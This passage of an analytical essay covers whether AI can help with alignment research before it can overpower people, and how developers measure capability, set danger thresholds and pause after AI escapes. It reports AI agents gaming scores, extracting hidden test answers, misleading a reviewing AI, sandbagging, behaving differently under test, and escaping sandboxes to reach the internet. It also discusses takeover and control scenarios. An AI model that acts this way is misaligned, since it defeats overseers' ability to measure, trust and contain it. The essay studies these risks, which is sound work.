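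Developers could test whether an agent breaks its limits to finish a task or to gather resources by changing how tight the limits are. They could give it the same programming task twice, once with too little computing time and once with twice as much as it needs. An agent that is only trying to finish should break the limit only in the first case. If it also takes extra time in the second case, or keeps extra time after finishing, it is gathering resources that the task doesn't require. A careless agent might do the same, so the developers would also need to vary the size of the reward and the risk of getting caught, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as if it were weighing them.

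The difference also affects which abilities developers should limit. A system that removes obstacles only when they block its task has little reason to break a limit on something it doesn't need. An AI that designs proteins can work without an internet connection if it has enough computing power, but if its computer is too slow for the job, it has a reason to look for a faster one. Withholding abilities the task doesn't use therefore gives the system less reason to escape than weakening the abilities it does use.

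A system that cares only about its assigned task can still be dangerous if the task is very ambitious. Planning a bus route rarely requires control of the bus company's computers, but controlling nearly everyone's computers would make it easier to stop every reckless AI project in the world. An agent assigned to stop those projects could therefore have the motives that Omohundro attributes to his chess robot.

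## Whether AI can help with safety research before it can overpower people

An AI that helps people make later systems safe may need far less ability than one that carries out a pivotal act, because it does not have to stop anyone's project. Whether it can stay below the danger threshold depends on how hard safety research is, and on whether an AI good enough at that research could also take control from the people it works for.

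### Leike's minimal system

In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He meant an AI that is good enough at alignment research, and well enough aligned itself, to help people align its more capable successors. He thought people might never solve the whole alignment problem unaided but might be able to build such an AI.

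The helper could be useful without being smarter than the best human researchers, by working faster and trying more ideas at once. Leike, like Christiano, thinks judging an idea is much easier than coming up with one, so people could ask for a million ideas and keep the best, as long as they rarely mistake a bad idea for a good one.

An AI that helps with alignment research could work under tight limits. It wouldn't need the open internet or a way to act in the world, and it wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew as long as it was sometimes useful. But Leike warned that a very similar system could speed up AI development more than it speeds up safety, because day-to-day alignment research is largely the same work as other machine-learning research.

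In 2023, OpenAI set up a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever to pursue a plan like this. The team gave itself four years, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. It planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Carlsmith defends this route by arguing that an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research. Building a safe AI researcher therefore can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, and it may well be easier. Anyone who hopes that people can build a safe superintelligence should be at least as hopeful about a safe AI researcher, though Carlsmith accepts that people might not be able to build either.

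### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In 2025 Carlsmith described a range of ability that he calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". The most advanced AI systems are in it when two conditions hold:

- They are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to build AI safely, judge its risks and hold back when necessary, provided that people can get them to use their abilities for this.
- Taking control from humanity is not an option for them, given the precautions people have taken.

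Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range in which AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research but not capable enough to overpower people. The upper limit depends on what the systems could do, regardless of their goals. Carlsmith counts taking control as an option only if it would have a non-trivial chance of success, so a useful system with a hopeless escape plan is still in the sweet spot.

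Better precautions widen the range in which AI is capable enough to help with safety but not yet dangerous. AI can help improve those precautions by finding security flaws, watching for rogue systems or developing quick tests for new diseases. Suppose, on an invented scale, that AI becomes useful for safety at 55 and dangerous at 60. A system at 57 helps people secure their computers, which raises the danger threshold to 65. They can then use a system at 63, which would have been too dangerous before. This works only if people finish installing the defences before they switch on the stronger system.

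Carlsmith also points out that different kinds of help may have different sweet spots. An AI might be able to help governments agree on inspections before it can do good alignment research. He expects an AI's work on forecasting, computer security or devices that monitor chips to be easier to check than its work on the more philosophical parts of alignment. So a system that can't help with alignment research might still give researchers more time to do it.

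He isn't sure people will benefit from any of this. By the time AI can help enough, it may already be able to take over despite the precautions. Or the sweet spot may exist, but progress may be too fast for it to last long enough. If it covered six months of progress at today's rate, and AI research then became five times as fast, it would last about five weeks. Even with enough time, people might fail to get useful work out of the systems, or might not be able to tell that they are in the sweet spot.

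One reason for optimism is that an AI able to take over could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. Carlsmith notes that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem to make sure its successors shared its goals. But it could seize power by hacking or persuasion before doing that research.

A participant in another discussion made a related point about people who expect AI to be wildly dangerous by the time it becomes useful. If ability grows gradually, they must also expect an earlier stage when weaker AIs are dangerous but not yet useful. That combination is odd, though not impossible, and a sudden jump in ability could skip the stage.

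The sweet spot also varies between developers. A critic of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that the most capable system a company could use safely if everyone did everything right may be much stronger than the one its actual staff could handle. Unless people stop improving AI, they will eventually leave the sweet spot and enter what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take control and people have to rely on them not wanting to. The work done in the sweet spot therefore has to include ways of shaping what AI systems want.

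### Rogero's case against it

In October 2025 Joe Rogero argued that an AI able to solve alignment would almost certainly be too dangerous to use for that purpose. He was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. Greenblatt had imagined AI systems that outdo the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other computer-based research. Rogero thought there was about a 60 percent chance that the systems' abilities, speed and number would together let them take over the world.

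Rogero's main argument is that an AI capable of solving alignment would understand its own motives. Any set of instructions contains conflicts. An AI that has to be thorough and also finish by Friday can't ask about every trade-off, so it needs a good sense of which ones matter to its developers. A system that can reconcile the competing aims in its instructions can probably do the same with its own. Its job would also involve thinking about the motives of AI systems for the equivalent of years of human work. Rogero expects it to notice if its goals differ from its developers'. He was more than 90 percent confident that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be clever enough to wonder why it should solve it.

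He doubted that weaker systems could make meaningful progress on safety research. Even if an AI could be capable enough to help but too weak to overpower people, he expected that range of capability to be too narrow for developers to reach safely with current methods, and he thought the leading companies would go straight past it.

An AI can notice that its goals differ from its developers' without having a good reason to rebel. If it wants only slightly more computing time than they allow, it may find that rebellion isn't worth the risk of getting caught. Rogero's conclusion therefore also depends on his claim that nearly every degree of misalignment gives a clever enough system a reason to take power.

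### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt partly agreed. He didn't think people could hand over all safety work to AIs too weak to rebel. Whoever does all the safety work is almost by definition in a position to take over, because nobody else is checking. But he thought people could get a lot of helpful work from weaker systems without handing everything over, and that this could work even with systems that know they are misaligned, if people limit what those systems can do.

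In Greenblatt's version, the weaker systems multiply people's work on a smaller problem than alignment as a whole, which is how to align the first AIs able to take over the research. Those AIs would be only a little better than top human experts, and he thinks they may be much easier to align than vastly superhuman ones. He also questioned why Rogero assumed that they would have bad goals. Developers might avoid that with a serious effort, or possibly without one, although he thinks AIs at this level of ability are more likely than weaker ones to plot against their developers.

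Rogero answered that bad goals are part of the premise, because if people knew how to build a powerful AI without them, they wouldn't need that AI to solve alignment. This objection would be decisive if one method had to work at every level of ability. But Greenblatt's plan only needs a method that works for systems slightly more capable than human experts, and those systems would then help find the next method.

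It turned out that the two men meant different things by alignment.

| Question | Rogero | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| What does alignment require? | An AI that steers entirely by human values, even after reflecting on them | An AI that reliably does what people intend when they rely on it for safety research, without plotting against them |
| Does partial success make a capable AI safer? | Hardly at all, until people have nearly solved the problem | Yes, possibly by a lot |
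| Is a weaker AI easier to align? | Not much, because it takes most of the same understanding | Probably much easier |
| Can AI below the danger threshold help? | Not with alignment itself | Yes, by adding to human work |

Greenblatt's definition is still hard to meet, because the AI has to make a real effort on open-ended work that people can't easily check, and keep doing so after thinking about its own goals. But it doesn't need a complete account of human values. Much of the disagreement about the sweet spot therefore comes from different views of how useful the AI has to be.

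A commenter compared alignment to a building site where nobody knows what is under the surface. A large number of ordinary workers can shovel away sand, but more shovels won't help if there is rock below. The commenter expected sand on top of rock, with a lot of progress on the easier parts of alignment but not on deeper questions about what agents are and how they make decisions. Experiments in 2026 began to show how well AI can do the easier work.

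### Agents with a score to improve

In March 2026 Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that retrains language models to reduce faults such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A month later came a harder test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisor. A small model stood in for people and a larger one for the AI. The small model labelled training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find the best way to train the larger model from these labels. Their score was

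gap recovered = (*trained* − *weak*) / (*ceiling* − *weak*),

where *weak* is the small model's accuracy, *trained* is the larger model's accuracy after the agents' training, and *ceiling* is what the larger model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If these are 60, 75 and 80 percent, the training has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

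The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. In a programming version of the task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. The best method carried over to new tests in mathematics and programming, so it probably didn't depend on such tricks. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on a much larger commercial model, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance.

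The largest experiment came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked with Anthropic to test AI agents on ten faults, including deception, power seeking and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix it in a small language model.

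1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then writes up a training method.
2. Another AI checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains the model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the result on three to five safety tests and rejects it if the model has become noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

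The score is a geometric mean, which rewards agents for improving on every test. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap to a perfect result on one test and 10 percent on another scores 30 percent, where an ordinary average would give 50 percent. The agents improved the score for all ten faults. The winning methods also helped on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

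For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest was very uneven, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both raised the safety score and kept the model's general abilities intact, and a few rounds of trial and error might have fixed that. Picking the best of 150 results also favors lucky results. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of two points, the top result would be about five points too high on average. Researchers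 at the leading companies might also have done better than these 28 people.

The contest shows that cheap trial and error can work better than one careful guess. An agent's model use cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

A second experiment in the same study comes closer to Greenblatt's plan, because a weaker model worked on a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent. But the early version already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the early version's score on that same audit. Doing well on the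 ten known faults also doesn't rule out other faults.

The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the winning methods came from detected cheating, but the researchers warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

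### Agents with an open question

Most research doesn't come with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was how to understand and control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to safety research. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and access to powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would for a leading conference.

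Both rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the study's co-authors who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors', but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and wrote papers about what hadn't worked. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

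More money or time might not have helped, since both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers caught many of the faults the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a good researcher might have started again.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

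The agents that failed here ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that succeeded in the August experiment. The most important difference between the set-ups is probably that the August agents got a score after every attempt and didn't have to decide what would count as an answer or when to abandon an idea. Current AI seems to be much better at improving a score it is given than at deciding what to measure.

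### Judging whether the next system is safe

Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because people can already measure them. They contrast these faults with problems such as drawing out a model's knowledge, where it is hard to tell whether a method has worked. They also note that agents have no target to work towards when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for it. So the tasks resemble a real part of safety work, but not the hardest part.

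In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

Nobody can directly measure what a very capable AI would do with a real chance to take power. Researchers have to test something else, such as honesty in an invented situation, and judge how well the result predicts what the AI would do in the real one. People judge such questions unreliably, and an AI that learns from their approval will learn to produce research that looks right to them, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they don't notice.

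Another reason is that separate pieces of evidence can share a hidden weakness. Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that the next model is scheming. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the results are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. If all ten rest on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, it falls only to 11 percent. AI researchers that are copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

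Human research has these problems too. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible substance carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime, but a developer that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

A commenter on Rogero's argument cited a fictional scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team that illustrates this kind of failure. In the scenario, developers ask an AI called Agent-3, which is misaligned but isn't plotting against them, to align its successor. Agent-3 tries but fails, largely because, like the human staff, it can't tell success from failure. An AI like this could be below the danger threshold and still give its developers false confidence in a system above that threshold.

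Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much of the work is easier to check. He separates research that people can test by experiment from what he calls conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He is cautiously optimistic that testable research will be most of what people need to build a safe AI researcher. Doing a lot of it could also improve the tools for judging conceptual research, for instance by comparing different ways of using AI to find errors in arguments. He would even consider letting AIs that might be scheming do research that people can check thoroughly, though only temporarily.

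He accepts that combining the evidence into a judgement about safety is partly conceptual. His disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is therefore mainly about how much of this judgement will remain once AI has done the testable work, and whether people can do that part well enough. Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways AI could help with the judgement. Developers could train AI on similar questions with known answers, but they would need a way to tell whether the skill carries over to questions without known answers. Or they could break a large judgement into smaller ones that people can check, but somebody would still have to combine these and allow for any weaknesses they share.

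### Whether safety research keeps up

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures suggest that AI already does much of the work of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, with people still supervising. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

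All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's claim in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model does not appear in the 81-page document describing the models' safety.

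Still, AI has become useful for some safety work before becoming able to overpower people. AI agents can now fix measurable faults in language models, and although systems of this generation have broken into companies, none has come close to overpowering humanity. This counts against the view that AI must be catastrophically dangerous before it can help with safety at all. It doesn't refute Rogero, who would say that none of this work is progress on alignment in his sense. If making a superintelligence safe depends on the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues describe, an AI that can make them well may also be able to take over.

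AI also has to speed up safety research enough to keep pace with other AI research, which it speeds up too. Suppose 70 percent of the time in a safety project goes to work that agents can do ten times as fast, and the rest goes to work that needs human judgement. The project would take 37 percent as long as before, so safety research would go about 2.7 times as fast. If agents can speed up 90 percent of the work in other AI research by the same factor, that research would go about 5.3 times as fast. Safety research would then fall behind other AI research, even though it was moving much faster than before.

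Nobody knows the real proportions. Carlsmith points out that ordinary AI research also needs taste and judgement, so companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI that has them. Safety researchers could use that AI too. But commercial work can involve a lot of trial and error, which is much less acceptable when the error might be a misaligned superintelligence.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test how well AI handles the harder judgements before anyone has to rely on it. Researchers could give agents a problem that people solved after the agents' training data ends, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known result. They could also have one team hide errors in a large collection of papers and see how many another team finds with AI help. The more of these errors the second team finds, the more reason it has to trust its review of a real safety assessment, although the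 mistakes an AI makes by accident may not look like the ones people plant.

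## Finding a safe level and staying there

Carlsmith's sweet spot helps only developers that can tell when their systems are in it. They have to measure what a system can do, know roughly how much capability is dangerous, and hold back in time, even if their competitors don't. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to attempt this in 2026, after some of their agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

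### Measuring what a system can do

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent, which is the agent's time horizon. An agent that succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours, however quickly it works.

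METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best agents well, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. After an update in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. If an agent solves nearly all of them, METR has to guess how long a task would have to be for the agent to fail half the time.

The shorter estimates are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) explained that errors in its estimates of task length probably inflate the horizons of the most capable models. Correcting these errors might lower the horizons by about 30 percent, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent. A reported horizon of 12 hours might therefore be about 8 hours, or even less than 5.

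METR (2026) points out that horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. The original tasks mostly involved software and research. Horizons for mathematics are similar, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent that can do ten-hour programming tasks might manage only six to fifteen minutes of that work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. If danger depends on a combination of abilities, as in the earlier example with chemistry and persuasion, we can't tell from a horizon measured on software whether a system has that combination.

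The worst measurement problem came in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed how the hidden tests worked, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). According to R&D World, leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, and METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

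How to score a cheat depends on what people want to know. Someone who needs a working program should count it as a failure, because they still don't have the program. Someone worried about danger should take it more seriously, because the skill needed to find a hidden answer would also help in a real break-in. But counting it as a success doesn't measure danger accurately either, because it credits the model with a long piece of work it may not be able to do.

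Even without cheating, a test shows only what a system did under particular conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. People keep finding better prompts and connecting models to better tools. If an attack takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the attack about 11 percent of the time. Suppose somebody then writes a short program that detects a failed step and lets the model try once more. If the second try is independent of the first, each step succeeds 96 percent of the time and the whole attack about 66 percent of the time, although the model hasn't changed.

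OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. If it plans to let people download a model, its testers may also fine-tune it, as an attacker would. But they can't test the model with tools that haven't been invented yet.

A system might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is either to find a test that shows the model's real performance or to assume a cautious upper limit on its ability. That limit is hard to choose, because a test the model deliberately failed doesn't show how much better it could have done.

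Tests can also make a system look more capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing the model for release, reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Finding them is stronger evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, because it can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

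### What the companies count as dangerous

OpenAI's framework covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three such capabilities, each with two levels.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat by itself when connected to equipment |
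| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for months |

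At the High level, OpenAI has to secure the model during development and, for biology and cybersecurity, protect it against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. The framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

OpenAI uses the High and Critical levels to decide when it needs more precautions. Those precautions would raise the danger threshold, *d*, and neither level is *d* itself. In 2025 the company wrote that it had until then been confident its models were safe to release because of their limitations. It expected this to change soon and planned to rely on safeguards instead. In other words, OpenAI had been staying below *d* without having to try, and it did not plan to stay there by limiting what its models could do.

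The framework is also less specific about a system that acts against its developers. OpenAI lists resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and undermining safeguards as subjects for further research. It hasn't set a High or Critical level for any of them because it thinks its descriptions of how they would lead to severe harm aren't mature enough. So OpenAI has a published level for a model that helps someone make a known poison, but not for one that could escape and keep itself running. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post comparing the 2025 version with the previous one, praises the new version's clearer structure but says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

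Approaching or crossing a level has usually led to more safeguards. When its models neared High in biology in June 2025, OpenAI strengthened its protections, expanded testing and brought in outside experts. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

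On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, less than seven months after the company first released a model at the High level. Experts had watched Astra break out of a well-defended browser and take control of the computer underneath. In the same announcement OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI offered the most advanced cyber features only to selected testers.

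The effect of the safeguards is hard to judge. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests that used known tricks for getting past refusals, while Sol refused 59 percent. Somebody who tried ten independent tricks against Astra would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one success, although OpenAI also has classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model lets through. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the protections will also prevent some legitimate work on repairing flaws, so they make the model less useful as well as less dangerous.

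OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the computers around a test instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56 percent of trials and Astra never did. But in the AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as Sol. The two tests used different situations, so a model's behaviour in one may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the other. Astra may also have recognised some tests as artificial. According to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language news report *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI acknowledges that stronger models notice signs of an artificial test and change their behaviour to suit it.

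Anthropic's thresholds involve just as much judgement. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. Both statements can be true, but whether a model crosses the threshold depends heavily on where the company decides that significant help becomes dangerous.

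### How long a window would last

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. If the usefulness threshold were 10 points below the danger threshold, the leading systems would go from one to the other in about eight months.

This assumes that the danger threshold stays where it is. Let *w* be the width of the window in points, *r* the yearly rise in capability, and *s* the yearly rise in the danger threshold as people improve their precautions. The time before the window closes is then

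*w* / (*r* − *s*).

With *w* = 10, *r* = 15 and *s* = 0, the window lasts two-thirds of a year. If people repair software and improve monitoring fast enough to raise the danger threshold by 10 points a year, the window lasts two years. If they raise it by 15 points a year, the window never closes.

Measurement error shortens it further. Suppose a developer can measure capability only to within three points. The developer can then be sure a system is useful only if it scores at least three points above the lower threshold, and sure it is safe only if it scores at least three points below the upper one. That leaves four of the ten points, which take about three months to cross. A company that needs three months to test a model and prepare its release would have no time left.

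Nobody has located either threshold on the index, so nobody knows whether the real window is 10 points wide, 50 points wide, or nonexistent. Both thresholds shift with the job and the precautions, and two systems with the same score may not be equally dangerous. Only a catastrophe would show for certain that a system had passed the danger threshold. Accidents like the Hugging Face break-in are warnings, but they don't show how many points remain before that threshold.

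Danger may also rise and then fall as AI systems become more capable. There are reasons to expect the "safety tax", the extra money and time it takes to build a system safely, to be highest for systems moderately more intelligent than people. Systems about as clever as people have few ways to take over. They would find it hard to build up an independent power base or run a secret AI laboratory, and a company looking for a hostile AI in its own computers would have a good chance of finding it. Much later, researchers may know how to build minds that do useful thinking safely from the start, with little extra money or time. Systems moderately more intelligent than people would be dangerous before anyone had worked out how to do this.

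The middle is also where AI research is most likely to get ahead of safety research, because AI can automate some fields well before others, and progress in ability is easier to measure than progress in safety. If the tax were 10 percent of a developer's budget at first, 60 percent in the middle and 20 percent at the end, a company willing to spend 30 percent could cover it at the start and the end, but would need an agreement with its competitors to get through the middle. Such an agreement is worth preparing while the tax is still low, and AI might help people negotiate it.

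This hopeful picture of the far end depends on someone finding the methods. Even then, people would be relying on the systems' goals, so this is no reason to think that limited systems become safe again. A developer that wants to rely on limits has to stop before the middle or get other people to help it stop.

OpenAI has now estimated one part of the tax. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it says that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running them. With the same total computing power, a company that monitors everything would therefore get about 83 percent as much work done as an equally efficient company without monitoring.

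### What happened when developers stopped

After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers if they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

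The company used the time to separate its research computers from the internet more thoroughly and extend its monitoring. Simple detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these report a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not resume a training run until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

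Despite the new measures, there was another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between computers and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with each other despite their isolation. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the models now train without internet access.

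Anthropic also held back, halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Companies can therefore stop work that matters to them, at considerable expense. But the OpenAI pauses were short. If all progress had stopped for the two weeks in summer and the 11 days in September, the delay would have been about one point on Epoch's index, at 15 points a year. The true figure is probably lower, because other research continued. OpenAI paused training in response to the break-in and the September escape, and resumed each time once it thought it could contain its models better. Neither pause was meant to keep the models below a chosen level of ability, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would accept such a level for years.

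OpenAI now wants to decide earlier whether training is safe. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings surprises. Still, requiring them first would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

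### Whether competition carries developers past a safe level

A company that stops at a safe level may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. If the other company builds the dangerous system anyway, the first will have given up a lot without preventing it. MIRI's Technical Governance Team makes part of this case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions about how governments might respond to advanced AI. The team argues that racing makes it harder for developers to be cautious, do the necessary safety research or notice signs of danger.

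Changes in the companies' own rules support this. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause would then depend partly on how close competitors were, and a race is most dangerous when they are close.

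OpenAI's framework has a milder provision. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would prevent standards from collapsing, but one careless company could still lower the standard for a careful one, because safeguards can be stronger than a careless company's and still be weak. Much also depends on how honestly OpenAI judges the effect on overall risk, and a company under pressure will find it easy to conclude that another dangerous model makes little difference.

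There is also evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. OpenAI paused training while other companies were free to continue. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training despite having given up its general pledge. An unreliable agent can also lose a company money and customers, so caution is sometimes profitable.

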